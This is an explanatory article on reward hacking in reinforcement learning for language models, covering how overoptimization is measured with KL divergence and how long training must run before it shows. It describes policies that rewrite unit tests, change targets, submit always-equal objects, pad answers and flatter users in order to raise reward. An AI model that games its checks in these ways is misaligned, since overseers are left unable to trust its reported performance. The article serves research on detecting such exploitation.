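# How Long Training Must Run Before Reward Exploitation Becomes Visible

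## Why a training run can exploit its reward without anyone seeing it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it to make answers more helpful and to improve results in mathematics and programming. The reward is nearly always a simplified stand-in for what the developers want. Reward exploitation occurs when training raises the reward by means they did not intend. Most papers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering among the related terms.

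Developers usually test whether a training method is open to exploitation by training a model with it and looking at the result. What they find depends on how long the run lasts, how often they score the model during it, and how they measure quality. If they see no exploitation, there may have been none, or the test may have been unable to detect it.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training repeatedly samples responses from the policy for a batch of prompts, scores each response with the reward, and updates the policy's weights. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and each update is called a step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in total. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement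 Learning from Human Feedback*, training often runs through thousands or even millions of batches, though many experiments on reward exploitation stop after a few hundred steps. Developers can save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during the run and later score them with measures that weren't used in training.

Two algorithms for updating the policy recur in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward, and makes responses more likely when they do better than predicted. It also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their scores, so it needs no second network. It makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

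Both algorithms update the model using only the score. If one program solves the problem, another disables the tests, and both receive full marks, the update reinforces both.

The reward usually comes from one of two sources. For qualities such as helpfulness, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. The reward model outputs a single number, which is used as the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code returns the right output. Some developers also use a language model as a judge in place of human raters.

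Each source of reward leaves something out. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward model compresses many context-dependent preferences into one number, so an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can earn reward because raters tended to approve of responses that had them. A judge model's blind spots carry over into the reward it gives. Automatic checks are objective, but they rate only the outcome, not how the policy reached it.

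### Proxy reward, gold metric and distance

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward. To find out whether a higher proxy reward means better work, a tester needs a measure of true quality that training never uses, called the gold metric. The gold metric may be scores from a panel of human raters, a more complete set of tests or a stronger reward model.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which the proxy reward and the gold metric are easy to tell apart. The policy receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. The problem is in one file and the test is in another, and the policy can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the gold metric is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The policy can therefore earn the proxy reward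 by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can already reach. Each is an exploit, meaning one identifiable behaviour that earns reward without doing the task.

Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that developers often have to use a proxy because the real objective is difficult to measure, and that the danger lies in optimizing the proxy too much.

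Overoptimization is the form of exploitation in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold metric falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy can score well even on new prompts when the proxy is used to score them. Holding back some prompts therefore protects against overfitting but not against a flawed reward.

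"Too much" calls for a unit. The usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point. Suppose that a policy at first gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each, and that after training it gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. For each answer, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and weight it by the new probability:

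0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

The KL divergence of the current policy from the starting policy is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If an exploit occurred in one rollout in a thousand at the start and now occurs in half of them, the divergence is at least 2.8 nats.

A developer can also optimize against a proxy without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The method is crude, but in OpenAI's work on WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser, best-of-64 outperformed the policy trained by reinforcement learning. It also suits experiments because the KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 4 responses gives 0.64 nats, and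 reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses.

### What can go wrong in one run

When a tester scores a series of checkpoints with both the proxy reward and the gold metric, the gap between the two scores may widen, the gold metric may fall, or a particular exploit may appear. Papers report all three as reward hacking, but one can occur without the others.

A widening gap between the proxy and gold scores is the weakest evidence of reward exploitation, because the gap can widen while the gold score is still improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with a toy model in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent random noise. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy will, on average, have a gold score one point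 above average. Stronger selection raises both scores, and the gap grows without limit. In their experiments the gold score eventually fell, so this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines it as the proxy score minus the gold score and warns that the number changes with the proxy's units and zero point. Part of the gap may exist before training begins, so a tester should subtract the starting gap to see what training added, but still report both scores separately.

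A fall in the gold metric while the proxy rises is the sign of overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a clear example from training on medical questions, with rewards based on a grading rubric and a different medical benchmark as the gold metric. Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The gold score was then about 28% (72 minus 44), only about three points below its peak, though the gap had grown by fifteen. The gap therefore overstates the loss of quality several times over. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

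Finally, an exploit can appear without any fall in quality. It may be present before training starts, or it may raise the proxy on problems the policy was already failing. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models began using the exploit after their real performance had levelled off, while others replaced correct solutions with it.

Quality can also fall before an exploit becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on a set of tests with known gaps and used the complete set as the gold metric. The share of gold tests passed peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy score rose to 0.86. Outright exploits, defined as programs scoring at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests, did not reach a sustained quarter of rollouts until about step 164. Between those points,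 the policy increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the gold tests. A monitor that counted exploits would have raised no alarm for about sixty steps after quality began to decline.

### Gradual decline and sudden spread

Exploitation tends to follow one of two patterns. In the gradual pattern, the gold metric rises, flattens at a peak and then declines while the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found curves smooth enough to fit with simple formulas, although their gold metric was a large reward model standing in for human raters. Growing response length can produce this pattern without any abrupt change in behaviour. Raters often prefer longer answers, so a reward model learns to favour length, and the policy gradually adds words. The extra words may add useful detail at first, but later they are padding. Something similar happened during the development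 of DeepSeek-R1, when the reward from a model trained to judge helpfulness rose while results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

In the sudden pattern, a specific exploit is rare or absent for a long stretch and then spreads to most rollouts. Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on example solutions, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Exploitation was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. In two of them, exploitation peaked at 80 to 90% of rollouts during training.

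An exploit's onset is the step at which it becomes common, so a reported onset means little without the threshold for "common". Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define onset as the first step at which at least half of rollouts contain the exploit. Beigi and colleagues require a quarter of rollouts to contain it at two evaluations in a row. Their paper includes an example from step 40, more than a hundred steps before the onset they report, in which the model was already submitting an object programmed to count as equal to anything.

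Onset also varies from run to run. Deng and colleagues collected 325 coding runs covering 33 recipes. A recipe specifies everything about a run except the random seed, including the starting policy, the data and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. Runs of a single recipe reached onset at different steps, so one run gives only one sample from the range of possible onset steps.

### Three ways to miss exploitation

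A tester can miss reward exploitation by stopping a run too early. If Beigi and colleagues had stopped at step 100, they would have seen a rising proxy score, a gold score at its highest and few outright exploits, as they would with a sound reward. Statisticians call such a run censored because it ended before any onset, so the onset, if there is one, must come later. The same caution applies to a more encouraging result from Khalifa and colleagues. When they trained eight models directly, without the contaminated fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at arithmetic under the same flawed reward. Those six show that a loophole need not lead to exploitation within a given run, but they might have learned to cheat in a longer one.

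Testers can also miss exploitation by evaluating too rarely. Many evaluations compare only the starting policy with the final one. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, that comparison would show improvement as long as the early rise was larger than the three points lost later, and it would miss the better checkpoint at step 240. When exploits appear suddenly, checkpoints may need to be very close together to catch the change. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy that was already exploiting its tests on the gold reward for 80 steps, after which exploits made up 3% of rollouts. When they restored the flawed reward, the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps. A policy that has never used an exploit takes longer, 164 steps in the same experiment, but with one checkpoint every hundred steps, a policy could still look healthy at one checkpoint and be exploiting heavily by the next.

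Finally, the tester can use a measure that does not detect the exploit, such as the proxy reward itself. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the proxy alone cannot reveal these failures, since its score keeps improving. Cheating got into the fine-tuning data of Khalifa and colleagues this way. They followed common practice and kept every example solution that passed the test file, including those that had tampered with it.

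Independent measures can also miss reward exploitation if they cover the wrong qualities. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data and launched the update.

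## Measuring how far training has gone

A tester has to know how far a run went to judge whether it stopped too early. Most papers give the number of steps, which means little by itself because a step has no fixed size. Training for 3,000 steps would use about 1.5 million rollouts at the 512 per step of *DeepSeek-R1*, but only 48,000 at the 16 per step in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). The policy may also change a lot or hardly at all on each step, depending on the learning rate and any penalty for changing.

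A tester can also measure passes over the training data, KL divergence from the starting policy, and proxy reward gained since the start. Any of these can be misleading on its own.

### Steps and passes over the data

The number of passes over the dataset measures how many times the policy has trained on each prompt. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) used 35,000 mathematics problems with 256 prompts per step, so two passes took 272 steps. With 32 prompts per step, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, two passes would take nearly 2,200 steps.

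The number of passes over the data matters most for overfitting, since a policy that trains on the same problem many times may memorize its answer. The number of passes is a poor guide to exploitation because the policy samples new responses on every pass, and an exploit such as rewriting the tests works on almost any prompt, so it can spread within a small part of one pass. The experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* lasted only 20 steps of two prompts each, starting from a policy whose incorrect responses already often passed the verifier. The share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

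### How KL divergence grows with steps

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, the distance d, grows roughly in proportion to steps. If the KL divergence is 5 nats after 1,000 steps, it should be about 45 nats after 3,000, while d rises from 2.2 to 6.7.

An approximation in *GOPO*, by Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), helps to explain the square. For one small update with learning rate η and gradient g,

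KL ≈ ½ η² gᵀFg,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its weights. If k updates all push the weights in the same direction, the total change is k times as large and the KL divergence k² times as large. If the updates point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the KL divergence grows only k times. Growth close to the square suggests that training keeps pushing the policy the same way.

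For the same reason, a tester can't add up the KL divergences of single updates. Suppose each of 100 updates moves the policy by 0.0001 nats. If they all point the same way, the policy ends 1 nat from its start, but if their directions are unrelated, it ends 0.01 nats away. Training software often logs the divergence between one policy and the next, which is useful for spotting instability but doesn't measure the distance from the start.

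### What changes the distance covered per step

By the same approximation, doubling the learning rate doubles the distance of an update and quadruples its KL divergence. This complicates claims that a lower learning rate makes training safer. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied. Runs were stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and overoptimized at 10⁻⁶. Other things equal, the slower runs would cover about a tenth of the distance in the same number of steps, so they may have been stable partly because they had not gone as far.

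Batch size has a less predictable effect. A larger batch averages out noise in the gradient, so successive updates cancel each other less. With plain gradient descent, less noise also makes each update smaller. Adam and similar optimizers, which most developers use, rescale the gradient so that the learning rate largely sets the size of an update, so a larger batch may move the policy further per step. Zhao and colleagues found that, at a fixed learning rate, AdamW generally moved the policy further than Muon, a newer optimizer.

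The way an algorithm converts rewards into updates can change how far the model moves in a given number of steps. Choi and colleagues propose a method that resembles GRPO but uses only the ranking of the responses in a group. They calculate that, with eight responses per prompt, the squared size of the random part of its gradient is 1.7 times GRPO's. Their method matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, which they consider consistent with KL growing faster. Comparing the methods at equal steps can't separate the effect of better updates from that of larger ones.

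A KL penalty subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the penalty grows until it balances the gain in reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL divergence levelled off under the stronger penalties even as training continued. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would. A strong penalty can hold the policy almost at its starting behaviour. In a small controlled setting, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that raising β to 0.3 returned the accepted responses to the base model's mix of honest and exploiting ones, and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

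Policy size has no consistent effect on how far a policy moves in a given number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters had moved less than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps, although the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Compared at equal steps, the larger policy would have looked more resistant to overoptimization simply because it had moved less. Choi and colleagues found the opposite, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters needing only about half as many steps as one with 1.7 billion to reach the same KL divergence. They trained the smallest model for 500 steps, recorded its KL divergence and stopped the larger ones when they reached that value. The two studies used different models and algorithms, so a tester should measure KL divergence rather than infer it from the policy's size.

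### How little distance best-of-n covers

For best-of-n sampling, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives the KL divergence without any measurement. For n = 1,000, the natural logarithm is 6.91 and the fraction is 0.999, which leaves 5.9 nats. Larger samples add very little:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
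| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 1,000 to 60,000 increases the distance by only 30%. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion responses per prompt.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, although papers usually present it as exact. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, each with probability one half, and the reward favours one of them. For any n, the best-of-n policy can at most give the favoured answer every time, which puts it 0.69 nats from the starting policy, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers but doubtful for very short ones.

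### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both in improving the gold score and in overoptimizing the proxy reward. Best-of-n selects among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step. A policy trained with reinforcement learning to 10 nats has therefore not received the same amount of optimization as a best-of-60,000 policy, even though both have about the same KL from the starting policy.

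They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare optimization methods, for two reasons. Some changes to a policy, such as a habitual choice between two equally good phrasings, increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score. A very small change can also have a large effect if it targets the right behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* similarly argues that a policy need not move far to concentrate on an exploit that is already common near its starting point.

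In the 20-step run described above, the share of responses that were wrong but accepted rose from 39% to 97%. By the definition of KL divergence, a shift of that size can occur within as little as 0.8 nats of the starting policy, about a quarter of the value for best-of-64.

Comparing policies at equal distance from the start is still useful when two runs differ only in their reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a particular drawer, using a reward model that scored camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward was the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Policies trained on the image-based reward ended about as far from the start as policies trained on rewards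 that did not increase these failures. Greater distance therefore can't explain the extra failures, so the reward is the likely cause.

Work on forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training, also supports caution when comparing training methods. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between KL divergence and forgetting across a range of models, training methods and datasets.

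### Measuring KL in GRPO-style training

Recent training often drops the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples and note that other developers keep the penalty for stability. Single updates usually stay small even without the penalty (β = 0). *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that this is because learning from the policy's own rollouts limits the KL divergence of each step. These small steps can still add up, so the policy's distance from its starting point is worth measuring even if training does not use it. A tester who has saved the checkpoints can calculate it afterwards.

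A reported KL divergence means little unless the paper says which policy it is measured from, because that is not always the initial policy. In its controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the policy that produced the latest rollouts. Ackermann and colleagues study a method that periodically replaces the comparison policy with the current one. In both cases, the penalty term measures only recent movement. To show the full distance, Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold scores against KL divergence from the initial model. Resetting the comparison policy did better than any strength of ordinary KL penalty they tried.

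The direction also matters, because KL divergence is not symmetric. A tester can average over responses from the current policy, which penalizes new behaviour, or over responses from the starting policy, which penalizes lost behaviour. Suppose that an exploit rises from 20% of rollouts to 98% and nothing else changes. The divergence is 1.5 nats in the first direction and 2.6 in the second. As the exploit approaches 100%, the first value stays below 1.61, while the second grows without limit. *ARMOR* (2026) makes this argument about training collapse: under the usual penalty, which uses the first direction, a policy can shrink to a few shortcuts with little penalty if the comparison policy already used them. *ARMOR* calls this direction "reverse" KL, while *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* calls it "forward".

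Differences in units cause larger discrepancies. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), but many papers report the average per token. If the policy learns to write longer answers, the sum can rise while the average stays the same. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, reports a final value of 0.082 nats per token, which would be 41 nats over a 500-token response. That value covers only one of the paper's tasks, and the policy may have moved further on the others.

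Software estimates these values from samples. Let p be the current policy's probability for a sampled token and q the starting policy's. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators:

K1 = log(p/q)

K3 = q/p − 1 − log(q/p).

K1 and K3 both have the correct average on samples from the current policy, and K3 is usually less noisy. Either is suitable for logging, but they behave differently as penalties. When a developer adds K1 directly to the training loss, its average effect on the weights is zero, so it does not keep the policy close to the reference policy. Two runs with the same β can therefore move very different distances from the reference.

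### Proxy reward gained

The remaining measure is the increase in proxy reward since the start. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on this scale than on the KL scale. Still, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

The gain is meaningful only if both methods use the same proxy. Reward models have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A pass-or-fail reward also has a ceiling, so a policy that passes 99% of its tests has almost nothing left to gain, even though it may still be replacing honest solutions with exploits.

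KL divergence can also level off. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, it stayed at about 0.08 nats per token while training increased the margin between preferred and rejected responses from about 5 to 7. Recording both measures makes it possible to keep tracking training when one of them levels off.

The step count can overstate how far GRPO-style training has gone, because some steps do little. If every response to a prompt receives the same reward, none is above or below the group's average, so that prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of how far the policy has settled, and finds that learning slows when entropy is low. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a fitted relation, R = −a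 exp(H) + b, in which performance R approaches a ceiling as entropy H falls to zero. If entropy collapses at step 1,000, the next 2,000 steps are a weak test for exploits the policy has not yet tried.

### What to log and what to match

At each checkpoint, a tester should record the steps, total rollouts, passes over the data, KL divergence from the initial policy and proxy reward gained. The tester should measure KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts, state its direction, and give both per-response and per-token values. The report should also include the learning-rate schedule, batch size, optimizer and β. For GRPO-style training, the tester can also record entropy and the share of prompts whose responses received different rewards with little extra effort.

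The tester should compare two runs at equal distance d if they use the same algorithm but differ in their reward or policy size. If the runs use different optimization methods, it is better to compare them at equal proxy gain and report the KL divergence as well. Comparing at equal steps or rollouts is appropriate for measuring efficiency, but not for deciding which method is less prone to reward exploitation.

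When a mitigation changes the reward, the tester should score both runs with the original proxy, since the two training rewards are on different scales. Even then, a run with a successful mitigation may never reach the proxy score of the unprotected run, because exploits produced part of that score. The tester should then also compare gold scores and exploit rates at equal d, over the full range that both runs covered. If one run reached d = 6 and the other only d = 3, the comparison doesn't show how the second policy would behave beyond d = 3.

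## How far to run when quality declines gradually

When quality declines gradually, a run that stops before the gold metric's peak shows only improvement. If the run stops just after the peak, the loss is too small to separate from measurement noise. To choose a length, the tester must estimate where the peak lies and how quickly quality falls beyond it. The tester can calculate both from formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence.

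### A reward model in place of human raters

Tracing such a curve with human raters would be expensive because the effects are small and fitting the curve takes many measurements. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions.

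The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. For each comparison, the researchers sampled two responses to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They then optimized against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

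Human raters often disagree, but the labels in this design are perfectly consistent because the response with the higher gold score always wins. The design also leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. In the published version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Two similar models are likely to share some mistakes, and scoring with the gold model can't reveal the mistakes they share.

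### The two laws and their peaks

Let R be the average gold score relative to the starting policy, so that R = 0 at d = 0. For best-of-n, the fitted law is

R = d(a − b d),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(a − b log d),

with natural logarithms. The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy, and they take different values in the two laws.

If b were zero, the gold score would rise in proportion to distance. The b term lowers the gain per unit of distance as the policy moves away from its start. This gain falls steadily with distance in best-of-n, but more slowly in reinforcement learning, where it falls by the same amount each time the distance doubles.

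The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, which gives

d* = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b).

One figure in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but by this algebra a/(2b) is the distance at which the score peaks.

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b. Setting it to zero gives log d* = a/b − 1, so

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b d*.

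Now suppose that a run continues to c times the peak distance. Its gold score is

c d* (a − b log c − b log d*) = c d* (b − b log c) = b d* × c(1 − log c).

Dividing by the peak score leaves c(1 − log c). The same steps for best-of-n give c(2 − c). Both coefficients cancel, so the shape around the peak is the same for any run that the law fits, whatever its reward model:

| Distance relative to the peak | KL divergence relative to the peak | Gold gain, reinforcement learning | Gold gain, best-of-n |
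|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 97% | 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 97% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% | −195% |

These percentages are calculated from the fitted laws, not measured. They are shares of the gain over the starting policy, so 0% means the policy is back at its original quality.

### How far past the peak to go

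The curve for reinforcement learning is very flat near its peak. A policy at 0.75 times the peak distance has almost the same gold score as one at 1.25 times, although the first is still improving and the second is getting worse. The score stays within 5% of its maximum from 0.70 to 1.33 times the peak distance, a range over which the KL divergence grows 3.6-fold.

Close to the peak, the share of the gain lost is about half the square of the overshoot, measured as a fraction of the peak distance. Running 10% past the peak loses 0.5% of the gain, and running 20% past it loses about 2%. If a tester can only distinguish checkpoints whose scores differ by at least a tenth of the peak gain, the run has to reach about 1.5 times the peak distance before the tester can detect a decline. At twice the peak distance, the loss is 39% of the gain and easy to detect.

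*Rubric Dropout*'s medical run showed a small loss of this kind. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports others, in policies trained on medical questions with rewards from a weak judge model. Choosing the final checkpoints, where the weak judge's reward was highest, lowered the reference judges' consensus reward by only 0.45% to 1.81% compared with the best checkpoint. A tester with a small evaluation set could easily have concluded that those runs had plateaued.

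Without a KL penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to steps, so the table also gives a rough guide to run length. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000, it should keep 89% of its gain at step 1,500 and 61% at step 2,000. It would not return to its starting value until about step 2,700. A tester who compares only the first and last checkpoints would therefore report an improvement for any run that ended before then.

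The peak can't be identified until the run has passed it. A workable rule is to continue until the policy is twice as far from its starting point as the best checkpoint so far. If a later checkpoint scores higher, the stopping distance is recalculated from that checkpoint. When running that far is too expensive, 1.5 times the distance is a reasonable minimum if the gold metric is precise enough to detect an 11% drop from the peak.

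A run that shows no decline can still give a lower limit for the peak. Suppose training ends at d = 6 and the tester would have noticed a 5% loss. If the law holds, the peak must lie beyond 6/1.33, or about d = 4.5. The run gives no evidence that the gold score would have kept rising after d = 6.

With a KL penalty, the policy may settle before the quality peak or only slightly past it, in which case extra training steps will not reveal the decline. To test how robust the reward is, a tester should weaken or remove the penalty. A tester can keep the penalty to check whether a particular penalized run is safe, but the result then applies only to that penalty and how far it lets the policy move.

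### Larger reward models move the peak outward

The peak's position depends mainly on the proxy's quality. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could use one value of a for reward models of all sizes, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A smaller b makes the peak higher and more distant.

A change in b can move the peak a long way because the peak's distance depends exponentially on a/b. If the peak is at d = 10, then a/b = 1 + log 10, or 3.3. Lowering b by 10% moves the peak to d = 14.4 and more than doubles the KL divergence there, from 100 to 208 nats. For best-of-n, the same reduction in b with a unchanged would move the peak outward by only 11%. A predicted peak is therefore unreliable, since a modest error in the fitted b becomes a large error in the distance.

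A test of fixed length therefore becomes less demanding as the reward model improves. Suppose a developer replaces a small reward model with a larger one, repeats the old 1,000-step test and no longer sees quality decline. The larger model may have removed the problem within the range that matters, or it may have moved the peak in quality to step 1,500.

A larger reward model can also make the policy change more slowly during training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the synthetic design with openly available models, including a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They normally trained with PPO for 3,000 steps, but the policy changed more slowly with their largest proxy (1.3 billion parameters), so they extended some runs to 6,000. Part of the difference between training on a single reward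 model and training on an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines, appeared only after step 3,000.

### How the preference data matters

More training data for the reward model also raises the gold score and reduces overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found very little improvement below about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the size of the reward model. With so few comparisons, the reward models predicted preferences barely better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, so the law predicts less precisely how extra data moves the peak.

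Repeating the same comparisons didn't help. Guessing between two responses gives a loss of 0.693, and lower is better. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The gold score after optimization also didn't improve with the repeated passes, but it improved substantially with the new data.

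Label noise makes the decline easier to see. In their version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 25% of comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With clean labels, they found it difficult to observe overoptimization under best-of-n, even with up to 12,500 responses per prompt (d = 2.9). With noisy labels, the gold score visibly declined within the same range. The gold score may also have peaked with clean labels, but near the end of the range or beyond it. Going further would have required a lot of compute, since generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts already took about 700 hours of GPU time.

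Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss on held-out comparisons can withstand about the same amount of optimization, even if they differ in size and amount of data. Among similar models, however, the loss is a poor guide. When Coste and colleagues trained several reward models on identical data with different random seeds, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The old peak may therefore not apply after a tester changes the reward model, even just by retraining it with a new seed.

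### Whether larger policies peak sooner

In the comparison described earlier, the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not appear to find the flaws in the reward model sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both policies. Gao and colleagues found similar results with a second reward model, though they tested only these two policy sizes and warned that a wider range might reveal a trend. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) still cites the result to support its choice of policy.

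Newer evidence is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated its medical experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reference judges gave larger policies higher scores. The training judge gradually credited more rubric items, and the reference judges rejected a growing share of these new credits. That share, a measure of exploitation, grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

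*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) provides evidence for the opposite. When the reward came from a language model that reasons before it judges, the gold score peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored highest near the end of the run, so their true peaks may have come later. A 300-step test would have shown a decline only in the largest policy.

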